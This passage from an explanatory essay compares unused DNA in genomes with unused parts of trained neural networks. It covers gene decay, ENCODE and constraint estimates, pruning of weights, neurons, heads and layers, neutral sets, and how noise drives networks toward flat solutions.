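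Even a gene with a single fault is unlikely to be repaired. Suppose any change to any of 100 letters in a gene would disable it, and each of these letters mutates once in 100 million generations. A disabling mutation then occurs once per million generations, as before. To repair the fault, a mutation has to change the same letter back to the original rather than to either of the other two alternatives, which happens about once in 300 million generations. If the gene remains useless, the chance that this repair comes before a second disabling mutation is about 1 in 300.

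A large population has a much better chance of recovering a gene that becomes useful again while it has only one fault. The population in each of Lenski's flasks grows to about 500 million cells a day. At the original strain's mutation rate, a cell with any particular one-letter repair should appear about once a month, and selection could then spread its descendants. If the gene has been deleted, as the ribose genes were, no such repair can restore it.

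*The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches* cites an estimate by Marshall and co-workers that a lost form is highly unlikely to return after more than 10 million years. If a generation lasts five years, 10 million years is two million generations. At one disabling mutation per million generations, an unused gene would have about a 14% chance of still working after that time. Complex structures usually depend on many genes, and if a structure needed ten genes that had no other use, the chance that all ten still worked would be about two in a billion.

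The enamel gene *ENAM* has decayed in some mammals that lost their enamel or all their teeth. Biologists can tell whether selection still protects a gene by comparing how often it gains mutations that alter its protein with how often it gains silent ones. The ratio, adjusted for how many mutations of each kind are possible, is about 1 if the gene is neutral and lower if selection removes harmful changes. In an analysis discussed in *Molecular Tooth Decay*, the ratio was 0.51 in lineages where *ENAM* worked and 1.02 in those where it was broken. No lineage had regained enamel after the gene decayed.

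Other traits do seem to have come back. *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution* mentions lizards that regained lost toes and the ability to lay eggs. Other proposed cases include wings in insects and a coiled shell in slipper limpets. Researchers infer these returns from family trees and generally don't date the loss and the return, so it is hard to say whether the traits came back within the 10-million-year limit.

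A trait can also return long after its loss if its genes are still used for other traits. A lizard that has lost one toe presumably still needs most of its toe genes to grow the others. Restoring a lost organ may also take only a few genetic changes, as cavefish show. When biologists cross fish from two different blind populations, some of the offspring can see, because different genes are damaged in each population and each parent supplies working copies of the genes that are damaged in the other.

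### Can an inactive neuron switch back on?

A dead neuron's own gradient can't revive it, but changes elsewhere in the network can. Suppose a neuron outputs −a + 0.5 when that number is positive and zero otherwise, where a is a signal from earlier layers. If a is always between 1 and 2, the neuron always outputs zero. If training changes the earlier layers so that a sometimes falls to 0.2, the neuron outputs 0.3 on those inputs and receives a gradient again.

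Weight decay can also revive the neuron. Many training programs exempt the added constant, here 0.5, from decay. The weight of −1 then shrinks to −0.5 in about 23,100 steps at the settings used earlier, after which the neuron starts to switch on when a is close to 1. If the constant decays too, their ratio never changes and the neuron stays off. Neither kind of revival depends on whether the neuron would be useful.

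Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, followed this process in a small language model with six layers of 32,768 ReLU neurons each. They counted a neuron as off if it output zero for all 8,192 tokens in a batch. The first and last layers developed in opposite directions.

| | On in the first batch | Switched on during training | Switched off during training | On at the end |
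|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 13.2% |
| Last layer | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 95.6% |

A neuron that was off at the start could come into use, especially in the last layer. Later in training, switching off was effectively permanent. At step 50,000 of a million, about 30% of the model's neurons were off. Wild and Anderson forced those neurons to stay at zero for the rest of the run and found no statistical difference in accuracy. Performance collapsed when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

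The usual explanation for dead neurons is that an unusual batch pushes a neuron so far that it never switches on again. Wild and Anderson doubt this because few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many did afterward. Their other runs give less clear evidence. With a peak learning rate of 0.001, 77% of neurons were still in use at the end, compared with 70% at 0.003, as one might expect if large steps cause some of the deaths. But raising the rate to 0.005 made no further difference.

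Wild and Anderson's model benefited from starting with more neurons than it kept. When they trained a second model whose layers had only as many neurons as the first had ended up using, it performed substantially worse and again abandoned a similar share of each layer. They suggest that each layer can use only a certain fraction of its random starting neurons. If so, a wider layer would be better because it starts with more candidates, even if most of them fail.

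The masking experiment also does not show whether inactive neurons would have helped the model learn something new, because the model continued to train on the same kind of text. This question matters most for networks that must keep learning as their data changes. In reinforcement learning, for example, the share of nearly inactive neurons can grow during training while the network becomes worse at learning new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. The inactive neurons may be only part of the cause, since a network can also become hard to train when its weights grow very large.

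One remedy is to reset inactive neurons during training by giving each one new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. The network's predictions don't change at first, because the neuron still contributes nothing. But the neuron is now active on some inputs, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient. Once those weights move away from zero, the incoming weights receive a gradient too.

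## How much of a genome or a trained model is unused?

Estimates of how much of the human genome is unused range from about 20% to more than 95%, and estimates for neural networks differ almost as much. They differ mainly because researchers use different tests. Some check whether a part is active, such as whether a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA or whether a neuron ever switches on. Others remove the part and check whether that causes harm, and others look for signs that selection has preserved it.

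All of these tests can mislead. A cell can make RNA that it never uses. Removing a part may do harm only in conditions that nobody tried. Signs of past selection can outlast a part's usefulness. For example, the vitamin C gene would still have looked well preserved soon after primates stopped needing it.

### Parts that cover for each other

Suppose units A and B in a network each output 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise. A final unit outputs "cat" if their outputs add up to more than 0.5.

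| Units removed | A + B for a picture of a cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Right |
| A | 1 | Right |
| B | 1 | Right |
| A and B | 0 | Wrong |

A researcher who removes one unit at a time will conclude that both are unused, but the network can spare only one of them.

Removing units one at a time can overstate how many a network can do without. Suppose that 50 of 100 units are essential, 40 form 20 pairs in which either unit can replace the other, and 10 do nothing. Removing each unit separately makes 50 look unused, but the network can lose at most 30 together, one from each pair plus the 10 that do nothing.

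Removing genes one at a time can also miss genes that a cell can do without. Many bacteria have a gene for a toxin next to a gene for its antidote. Deleting only the antidote gene can kill the cell, but a cell that loses both genes often grows normally.

Biologists can delete about four-fifths of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, one at a time, without killing the cells in a rich laboratory medium. Some of these genes have backups, and others matter only in harsher conditions. In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains in more than a thousand conditions and found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one.

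### The onion test

Genome size is a poor guide to how complex an organism is. A pufferfish has about an eighth as much DNA as a human, and an onion has about five times as much as a human. The biologist T. Ryan Gregory challenged anyone who believes that nearly all DNA has a function to explain why an onion should need so much more of it than a person. This is even harder to explain because the largest genome in the onion's genus is more than four times the size of the smallest, though the plants live in much the same way.

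The onion test is compatible with a function for some noncoding DNA (DNA that doesn't encode protein), but it counts against any explanation in which every species needs nearly all of its DNA. One possible reply is that the amount of DNA matters, because species with larger genomes tend to have larger cells. The amount could then affect fitness even if most of the sequence did not.

### ENCODE's 80%

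In 2012 ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. The project counted any stretch of DNA that reproducibly showed a biochemical sign of activity, such as being copied into RNA or bound by a protein, in at least one type of cell.

Dan Graur and other critics replied that activity is not the same as function. A protein that binds to a particular six-letter sequence, for example, will have about 730,000 matching sites by chance on each strand of a genome of three billion letters. Transposons, which make up nearly half of the human genome, also produce activity, because many of them contain their own signals that start RNA production. These signals once helped the transposons copy themselves and may do nothing for the host.

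The critics also revived a 1972 argument by Susumu Ohno, who popularised the term "junk DNA". A child is born with about 70 new mutations. If 80% of the genome were functional, and only a tenth of the mutations in functional DNA were harmful, each child would have 5.6 new harmful mutations on average. If their effects are independent, average fitness would settle at e^(−5.6), or about 0.4%, of the fitness of someone with no harmful mutations. Couples would then need more than 500 children for two to survive, compared with between three and four if 8% of the genome were functional.

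The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, and parents would need far fewer children if selection often removed many harmful mutations at once. But the argument makes it hard to believe that most individual letters of the genome matter. It doesn't rule out functions that depend only on the amount of DNA.

Members of ENCODE wrote in 2014 that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence have different strengths and limits. The 80% figure is a reasonable estimate of how much of the genome is biochemically active, but it is poor evidence of how much DNA the body needs.

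### Signs of past selection

*Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes human DNA as the product of survivorship bias. Selection tended to eliminate mutations in important letters, while mutations elsewhere accumulated over tens or hundreds of millions of years. Letters that have changed unusually little are therefore likely to matter, and geneticists describe them as under constraint.

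*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) looked for stretches with unusually few insertions and deletions between pairs of mammals. In DNA that is not under selection, these changes occur more or less at random. If there is one every 100 letters on average, the chance that the next 500 letters contain none is about 0.7%. An excess of long unbroken stretches therefore suggests that selection removed the changes.

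Closely related species shared more constrained noncoding DNA than distant ones did, so such DNA seems to gain and lose its function fairly quickly. Comparisons between distant species will miss much of the DNA that became useful recently.

Later studies compared many more genomes. The Zoonomia project aligned the genomes of 240 mammals, and *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* cites an early estimate from the project that about 13% of the human genome is under some degree of constraint. Only 3.53% of letters passed a strict test for constraint at each letter. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* used a looser threshold, which 7.1% of letters passed in the comparison of mammals and 3.1% passed in a comparison of primates alone.

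| Test | Share of the human genome that passes |
|---|---|
| Biochemical activity in at least one type of cell (ENCODE) | 80% |
| Some constraint across mammals (early Zoonomia estimate) | about 13% |
| Few insertions and deletions (Rands and colleagues) | 8.2% |
| Single letters, 240 mammals, loose threshold | 7.1% |
| Longer constrained elements, primates | 5.1% |
| Single letters, 240 mammals, strict threshold | 3.5% |
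| Single letters, primates, loose threshold | 3.1% |

The primate figure for single letters is low partly because primates separated from one another fairly recently. Many useless letters are still the same in all primates because no mutation has changed them yet, so an unchanged letter is weaker evidence of selection. Tests of single letters also leave out the silent positions in working genes, such as the last letter of GAA and GAG. A functional share of roughly a tenth of the genome fits this evidence better than 3% or 80%.

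### Adding meaningless DNA and removing real DNA

In 2013 the biologist Sean Eddy proposed a control for ENCODE's measurements. He suggested putting random DNA into a human cell to see how much of it would show the same signs of activity.

Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, did a similar experiment in yeast and mouse cells. They built a copy of a 101,000-letter stretch of DNA around the human gene *HPRT1* with the letters in reverse order, which keeps the proportions of the four letters but destroys the gene and its control signals. The reversed DNA was inactive in mouse embryonic stem cells but widely active in yeast, so activity in yeast evidently doesn't require an evolved function.

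The mouse result gives ENCODE's side some support, because it suggests that mammalian cells don't copy just any DNA into RNA. But it concerns only one stretch of DNA in one type of cell. Also, most of the human genome's apparent junk isn't random, and cells may copy old transposons into RNA even if they wouldn't copy a reversed sequence.

Removal tests in whole mammals are rare. In 2004 researchers deleted two stretches of noncoding DNA from mice, about 2.4 million letters in total. The deleted DNA contained more than a thousand sequences that rodents share with humans, but the mice grew, lived and reproduced normally.

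This result doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of selection. In a population of a million, selection can preserve a sequence whose loss would reduce fitness by one part in 100,000. An experiment with a few hundred mice couldn't detect such a small effect. Some of the deleted sequences may also have had backups elsewhere in the genome.

### Forty years of pruning

Removing part of a neural network is much easier than removing part of a genome, because an engineer can set a weight to zero and run the network again. Engineers have done this since the 1980s, mostly to make networks smaller and faster.

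In 1990 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published a method called Optimal Brain Damage. It estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight w became zero:

increase in loss ≈ ½hw²

Here h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 scores only 0.05, so removing the larger weight would do less harm.

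The method assumes that training has finished and that the effects of removing several weights add up, which they often don't. Suppose two weights of 1 multiply the same input, which is always 1, and the correct output is their sum, 2. With half the squared error as the loss, removing either weight raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both raises it by 2, not 1. A successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, took such interactions into account, but a network with a billion weights has about half a billion billion pairs to account for.

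Many later methods simply removed the smallest weights. In their 2019 paper on the lottery ticket hypothesis, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. In small image networks, a subnetwork with less than a fifth of the weights could often match the full network. They proposed that a large network succeeds partly because it contains more possible subnetworks, so one of them is more likely to have starting values that train well. On this view, weights that are useless at the end of training may have been worth having at the beginning, as Wild and Anderson also suggest for neurons.

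Repeated retraining takes too much computation for large language models, so engineers turned to one-shot pruning, which removes weights without retraining. In 2023 SparseGPT removed at least half the weights of very large models with little effect on how well they predicted ordinary text. Another method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. In the earlier network y = w₁x + w₂z, where z is always 0, Wanda would give w₂ a score of zero however large it was.

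### Small weights and hard tasks

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argued that the weights that pruning removes often matter on harder tasks. They varied the difficulty in six ways:

- The amount of data for fine-tuning.
- The number of options in a multiple-choice question, from two to four.
- The length of the text in which the model had to find an answer.
- The number of worked examples in the prompt, from five down to none.
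- The size of the gap between human and model scores on a task.
- Whether the model had to produce a fact or choose from a list of answers.

On the easier versions of the tasks, removing about 10 to 15% of the weights, smallest first, did not do much harm. For instance, when the model Vicuna-7B was given five worked examples, it lost no accuracy from pruning up to 14% of its weights. With no examples, pruning within that range did lower its accuracy. The damage generally increased with difficulty, and the pruning methods SparseGPT and Wanda produced a similar pattern. Rounding the weights to fewer digits did not produce such a regular decline.

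Part of the pattern may arise because Yin and colleagues measured damage as a share of the unpruned model's score. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right with two options and 50% with four. If pruning reduced it to guessing, its scores would fall to 50% and 25%, which are losses of 29% and 50%. The harder version would seem more fragile even though the model had lost all its ability to do the task in both cases. This objection doesn't apply to the tests that varied the number of worked examples, because the chance of guessing correctly stayed the same.

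They then tested whether later training could repair the damage, using RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. They removed its small weights and fine-tuned it, keeping those weights at zero in one version and letting them grow back in another. Both versions did worse than models that kept the original small weights. But freezing many small weights at their pretrained values did little or no harm. Performance depended mainly on the values learned in pretraining, and less on being able to adjust those weights further.

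Yin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but they did not test whether more pretraining would restore what the model had lost.

The comparison with junk DNA is also loose, because a small weight may have affected predictions throughout training. Weight decay steadily shrinks any weight that has no effect on the loss, so if a weight hasn't faded by the end of a long run, the loss gradient probably helps maintain it, much as selection maintains a constrained stretch of DNA.

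### Neurons that rarely switch on

Dead neurons are a more convincing example of junk. Voita and colleagues found more of them in larger OPT models. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on their sample of text, though some of these might activate on other text.

Many of the active neurons in the same layers respond to only a few tokens. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that each detect one small group of tokens, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Such a neuron would look dead in any sample that didn't contain its tokens.

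With 95% confidence, a neuron that stays off for 20 million independent tokens switches on less than once in 6.7 million tokens. During a training run of 100 billion tokens, it could still have switched on up to 15,000 times. The real limit is higher, because neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. The share of dead neurons in a sample is therefore an upper limit on the share that never switch on.

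Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) found an even stronger dependence on the sample in *Sharing Matters*. They gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, the same statement in ten languages and recorded which neurons were inactive at the last token in all ten. Fewer than 10% of these neurons stayed inactive across every example of a test of factual knowledge. They counted neurons with negative outputs as inactive, although these outputs still have some effect on the network.

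Removing neurons gives better evidence that some are unused. Wild and Anderson's small model did just as well without its inactive neurons. They removed these neurons together, so the result can't be due to some of them backing up others.

### Inactive attention heads

An attention head is a part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. It assigns a weight to each available token and adds up the tokens' contributions in proportion to those weights. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whose contribution is often close to zero, so these heads often add almost nothing.

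In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, they switched off attention heads that looked inactive and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, they could switch off about 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The usual sign of inactivity, a large attention weight on the first token, identified fewer than 5%. The size of a head's output was generally a better guide.

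Sandoval-Segura and colleagues switched the heads off together, so their count avoids the error of removing them one at a time. But they chose a different set of heads for each input, so an engineer couldn't permanently delete 12% of the heads. They describe earlier work on Llama 2 in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The 12% figure may be slightly too high, because they compared several ways of choosing heads and used the best result for each model on the same exam.

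### Removing whole layers

A language model passes a running representation of the text through dozens of layers, and each layer adds its own output:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the representation that enters layer l, and fₗ is what the layer computes from it. An engineer removes a layer by leaving out its term.

Later layers tend to make a smaller relative change. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the others, the total after n layers has a length of about √n. The fourth layer then adds a vector 58% as long as the total so far, but the 80th adds one only 11% as long. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

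Csordás and colleagues found that the relative contribution of layers in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, drops sharply around the middle. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on how the model processed later tokens, but nearly every layer mattered for predicting the next token. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and produces few results the model can reuse. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems, but the main results also appeared in other Llama and Qwen models.

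Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to measure how much of a model's depth is in effective use by looking for the point where the layers stop building new features and start refining existing ones. For Qwen2.5-32B on school maths problems, this point came after 73%, 91% or 94% of the layers, depending on the measure. The share of layers that seem to do only refinement therefore ranges from 6% to 27%.

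Hu and colleagues found that effective depth, as a share of a model's layers, did not consistently increase with model size, extra training in reasoning, or problem difficulty. They acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. For one small reasoning model, the effective depth was 75% of the layers on common-sense questions and 7% on school maths.

The task matters even more when researchers delete layers. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment in which Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, which affected its maths but did not significantly affect its score on MMLU. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that deleting even one layer can sharply reduce scores in maths and coding, although deleting a few of the layers, such as some early ones in Qwen, made little difference. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025),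 deleting one or two layers severely damaged long chains of reasoning, and the models often got stuck in loops.

One reason may be that errors build up over a long answer. Suppose deleting a layer raises the chance of a serious error from 0.1% to 1% per step. This hardly affects a one-step answer, but the chance of getting through 200 steps without such an error falls from 82% to 13%.

Researchers disagree on whether early or late layers are easier to remove. Studies that use multiple-choice questions often find that later layers are easier to remove. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Apart from the first few layers, which were essential, removing a later layer did more damage than removing an earlier one. These results are compatible if late layers mainly refine probabilities, as Csordás and colleagues suggest, because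 perplexity depends on the exact probabilities, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer gets the highest one.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared ways of choosing which layer to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer chosen by a common similarity measure raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting the one chosen by testing the effect of swapping two layers raised it by only 2.5%. Copying one layer over another was a much worse test than swapping them in this model, but the two tests worked equally well in Llama-3.1-8B. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites related work in which the layers that looked redundant changed with the goal used to select them. These results make it hard to treat redundancy as a fixed property of a layer.

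A layer with a small effect isn't necessarily unused. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) estimates that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would roughly halve it, even though many layers make similar small adjustments. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) likewise distinguishes a layer whose output is partly redundant from one that computes nothing useful.

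### Does junk usually turn out to be useful?

The history of junk DNA partly resembles that of neural network pruning, in that researchers in both fields found uses for parts that had seemed dispensable. Protein-coding sequences make up only about 2% of the human genome, but estimates of evolutionary constraint suggest that roughly a tenth of the genome is functional. In language models, removing some layers or small weights made no difference on easy tests but reduced performance on maths, long reasoning and other hard tasks.

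Research on genomes and neural networks doesn't support the idea that everything called junk will turn out to have a use. Nearly 90% of the human genome still shows no clear sign of evolutionary constraint, and ENCODE's evidence of biochemical activity doesn't change that. Some neurons in language models stay inactive on every text researchers have tried, and removing them did no harm, at least in Wild and Anderson's small model.

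Genomes and trained networks differ quite a bit, though, in how much of them still looks like junk. Dewulf and colleagues checked the open model Rnj-1 and found that only about 1% of its neurons were dead. A new transposon can enter a genome without ever having been useful to the organism, and if the population is small, selection may not remove it. By contrast, most of a network's weights receive a training signal from the beginning, so a weight that looks unimportant at the end has usually had many chances to become useful.

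*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) compares the effects of mutations in nine organisms with the results of 568 published experiments in which researchers removed a major component from an AI system's design. Removing the component was harmful in 68% of the experiments, neutral in 19% and beneficial in 13%. We can't infer from these figures how much of a trained model is unused. Researchers often publish such experiments to show that a component they added is worth having, so harmful removals are probably overrepresented. Removing a component from a design also differs from deleting weights after training, because researchers can retrain the new design and let the remaining parts take over the work.

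## When many internal designs give the same outputs, which one results?

Two genomes or two networks that differ only in ways that don't affect their outputs get the same score, so the score doesn't directly determine which one results. The outcome still isn't purely random, because noise tends to move both populations and networks towards designs that small changes don't disrupt. Evolution and pretraining are also both more likely to find an output if many designs produce it.

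### Neutral sets in RNA

A neutral set is the set of all genotypes, or all parameter settings, that produce the same scored behaviour. Biologists usually call it a "neutral network", a term unrelated to neural networks.

The standard example is RNA, a chain of letters much like DNA. The chain folds back on itself where its letters can pair. G pairs with C or U, and A pairs with U. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's shape, which a computer can predict from the letters. Replacing a G–C pair with A–U often leaves the shape unchanged.

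A chain of 20 letters has 4²⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. In *The arrival of the frequent* (2014), Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis counted only 11,219 shapes among them, so each shape has nearly 100 million sequences on average.

According to *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, the neutral set of a common shape extends across the space of possible sequences, while a rare shape's set is split into many small pockets. The sets for different shapes also lie close together. Starting from any chain of 100 letters, 15 mutations are enough on average to reach at least one example of every common shape.

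Members of a neutral set can differ in how many mutations leave their output unchanged and in which new outputs a mutation can produce. Toussaint and Igel, in *Neutrality*, give an example from the genetic code. The triplets CGA and AGA both specify the amino acid arginine. Each has nine possible single-letter changes, of which four leave the amino acid unchanged for CGA but only two do so for AGA. CGA is at least two mutations away from specifying lysine, but a single mutation turns AGA into AAA, which does. If lysine became useful at that spot, an animal with AGA could therefore have offspring that gained it in one step.

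### Populations gather where mutations do less harm

Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), worked out how a population spreads over a neutral set. Suppose three genotypes, A, B and C, are equally fit. Single mutations connect A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Each genotype has ten possible mutations, and the rest are fatal, so A and C have one harmless mutation each and B has two.

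Let b be the number of individuals with genotype B, and a the number with A, which by symmetry is also the number with C. If a fraction μ of offspring mutate, the numbers in the next generation, before any overall growth, are

A: (1 − μ)a + μb/10

B: (1 − μ)b + 2μa/10

The proportions stop changing when a and b change by the same factor, which requires b/a = 2a/b. Then b² = 2a², so the population's proportions are 1 : √2 : 1.

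| | A | B | C | Harmless mutations per individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.33 |
| Large population | 29.3% | 41.4% | 29.3% | 1.41 |

B is no fitter than A or C, but more of its mutant offspring survive. The population therefore becomes slightly more robust, although selection did not act directly on robustness.

The same method works for larger neutral sets. It uses a table with a row and a column for each genotype, with 1 where a single mutation connects two genotypes and 0 elsewhere. The population's proportions are the table's principal eigenvector, so replacing each genotype's proportion with the sum of its neighbours' proportions multiplies every proportion by the same constant. That constant is the average number of harmless mutations. It doesn't depend on the mutation rate, as long as the population is large and the genotypes outside the set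 are much less fit.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA chains of 18 letters, using a neutral set of 51,028 sequences. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutations, and on average 12.0 of them keep the chain in the set. The theory predicted that a large population would average 15.7 such mutations per sequence, and the simulations matched this whether they started from fragile or robust sequences.

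The effect disappears if the population size times the mutation rate is much less than 1. Each new mutation then either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the whole population shares one genotype at a time. In the example, such a population would move from A to B as easily as from B to A, so it would spend equal time at all three genotypes and average 1.33 harmless mutations. Van Nimwegen and colleagues compare such a population to a blind ant that tries random steps and stays put when a step would take it off the network.

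Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, tested the prediction in the laboratory. They evolved a bacterial enzyme and kept any mutant with at least 75% of the original activity. In each of 22 small populations, they tested one mutant per generation and kept it only if it passed. In one large population, they tested 435 mutants per generation and kept all that passed. At the end, 50% of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the small ones. The enzymes from the large population were also more stable.

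Bloom and colleagues ran the large population only once, but the result matches the theory well. They expect the same effect in many viruses and some bacteria. In humans and other multicellular organisms, the population size times the mutation rate is probably too small for the effect to occur. Where the effect occurs, sex may strengthen it, since *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) shows that mixing genes also concentrates a population in the robust parts of a neutral set.

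### Survival of the flattest

Flatness is how little a small change to the genes or parameters affects fitness or loss. When mutations are common enough, a flatter genotype can outcompete a fitter one.

Suppose a fast replicator makes 1.5 copies of itself in the time a slow one makes 1. A mutation ruins a copy of the fast replicator 90% of the time and a copy of the slow one 30% of the time. If each copy has U mutations on average, the fast replicator makes 1.5e^(−0.9U) working copies and the slow one makes e^(−0.3U). The fast replicator therefore makes more working copies when U is below about 0.68 and fewer when U is above it. For example, it makes 1.37 to the slow one's 0.97 at U = 0.1, but only 0.61 to the slow one's 0.74 at U = 1.

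Wilke and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, studied small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They evolved each of 40 ancestors into two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the low-mutation population produced a program that copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the faster one always won at low rates and the slower one at high rates.

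Viroids, small circles of RNA that infect plants, gave a similar result. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a competition between a fast, fragile viroid and a slow, robust one in the same plants. The fragile viroid won under normal conditions, but the robust one won under ultraviolet light, which causes mutations.

Flat populations don't always win at high mutation rates. In simulations of replicating molecules, *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports that they lost to steep populations in every competition except one, in which the mutation rate was close to the highest the steep population could survive. Most organisms have much lower mutation rates than these, so survival of the flattest is probably important mainly for viruses and similar replicators.

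Evolution can make neural networks more robust too. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, networks copied themselves with a high mutation rate, and the share of fatal mutations fell over time. But these networks evolved as a population, and developers don't train language models that way.

### How noise makes a trained network flatter

Ordinary training has no population, but its noise can still push a network towards flat solutions. Consider a network with two weights in a row:

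y = uvx

In every example, x is 1 and the correct output is 1, so any weights with uv = 1 have zero loss, such as u = 1 and v = 1, or u = 4 and v = 0.25. If the loss is half the squared error, the two curvatures at such a point add up to u² + v². This sum is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second, so the second pair is much more sensitive to small disturbances.

Without noise, a network that reaches u = 4 and v = 0.25 stays there, because the gradient is zero. Now suppose that the training program randomly adds or subtracts 0.5 from the correct answer at every step, which is a form of label noise. If the output misses the altered answer by e, gradient descent changes u by −ηev and v by −ηeu. It follows that

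new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (u² − v²)

The factor is slightly below 1 whether the error is positive or negative, so the noise gradually makes the two weights equal in size, where the solutions are flattest. With a learning rate of 0.01, the difference between u² and v² halves in about 26,000 steps.

Two groups proved more general versions of this in 2021. Alex Damian, Tengyu Ma and Jason Lee showed that training with label noise behaves as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness, whose strength depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of label noise. Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora described how noise moves a network along a set of zero-loss solutions. This movement takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, so dividing the learning rate by ten makes the movement about a hundred times slower.

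The noise has to continue after the loss reaches zero. If the answers are fixed and the network gets every one exactly right, every batch has a zero gradient and the weights stop moving, however sharp the solution is. Language models rarely reach this point in pretraining, because the same words can continue in different ways, and this variation acts somewhat like label noise. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which weakens the effect of this noise.

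Weight decay would also make u and v equal in this example, because the smallest weights that satisfy uv = 1 have the same size. So it may be hard to tell how much of the flatness in a real training run comes from noise.

The mechanism also differs from the one in evolution, where a robust genotype becomes common because more of its mutant offspring survive. A network moves towards flatter solutions because the error changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other weight.

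### Does flatness mean anything?

In the example, the network with u = 4 and v = 0.25 is eight times as sharp as the one with u = v = 1, but the two give the same output for every input, so they must do equally well on new data. This is a problem for the idea, proposed by many researchers, that flat networks make better predictions on new data.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this objection in 2017. In a network of ReLU neurons, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change any output. Repeating this can make almost any solution look arbitrarily sharp.

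One reply is to measure disturbances relative to the size of each weight. Raising both weights by 1% raises the output by about 2% in either version of the example. Another reply is to measure the volume of the surrounding region in which the network behaves much the same. Changing u from 1 to 4 and v from 1 to 0.25 stretches that region in one direction and compresses it by the same factor in the other, so its volume doesn't change. The measured volume would change for a neuron with more incoming weights than outgoing ones, unless the measure corrected for the difference.

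Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to estimate such volumes, weighting each region by how likely the network's random starting weights are to fall inside it. Regions were smaller around networks that had memorised their data and did badly on new examples. They also found that some regions have infinite volume in the ordinary sense. For example, a standard set of handwritten digits never uses a few of its pixels, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value.

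These replies answer the objection for some measures of flatness, but they don't show that flatness causes good predictions. A gradient step also depends on the actual sizes of the weights, so ordinary flatness can affect where training ends up even if it is a poor predictor of performance on new data.

The objection matters less in evolution because a gene can't be rescaled. Mutations change particular DNA letters at particular rates, which provides a natural measure of how much a typical mutation would harm an organism.

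### Outputs that many designs produce

Besides the bias among designs with the same output, a second bias affects which output appears, because some outputs have far larger neutral sets than others.

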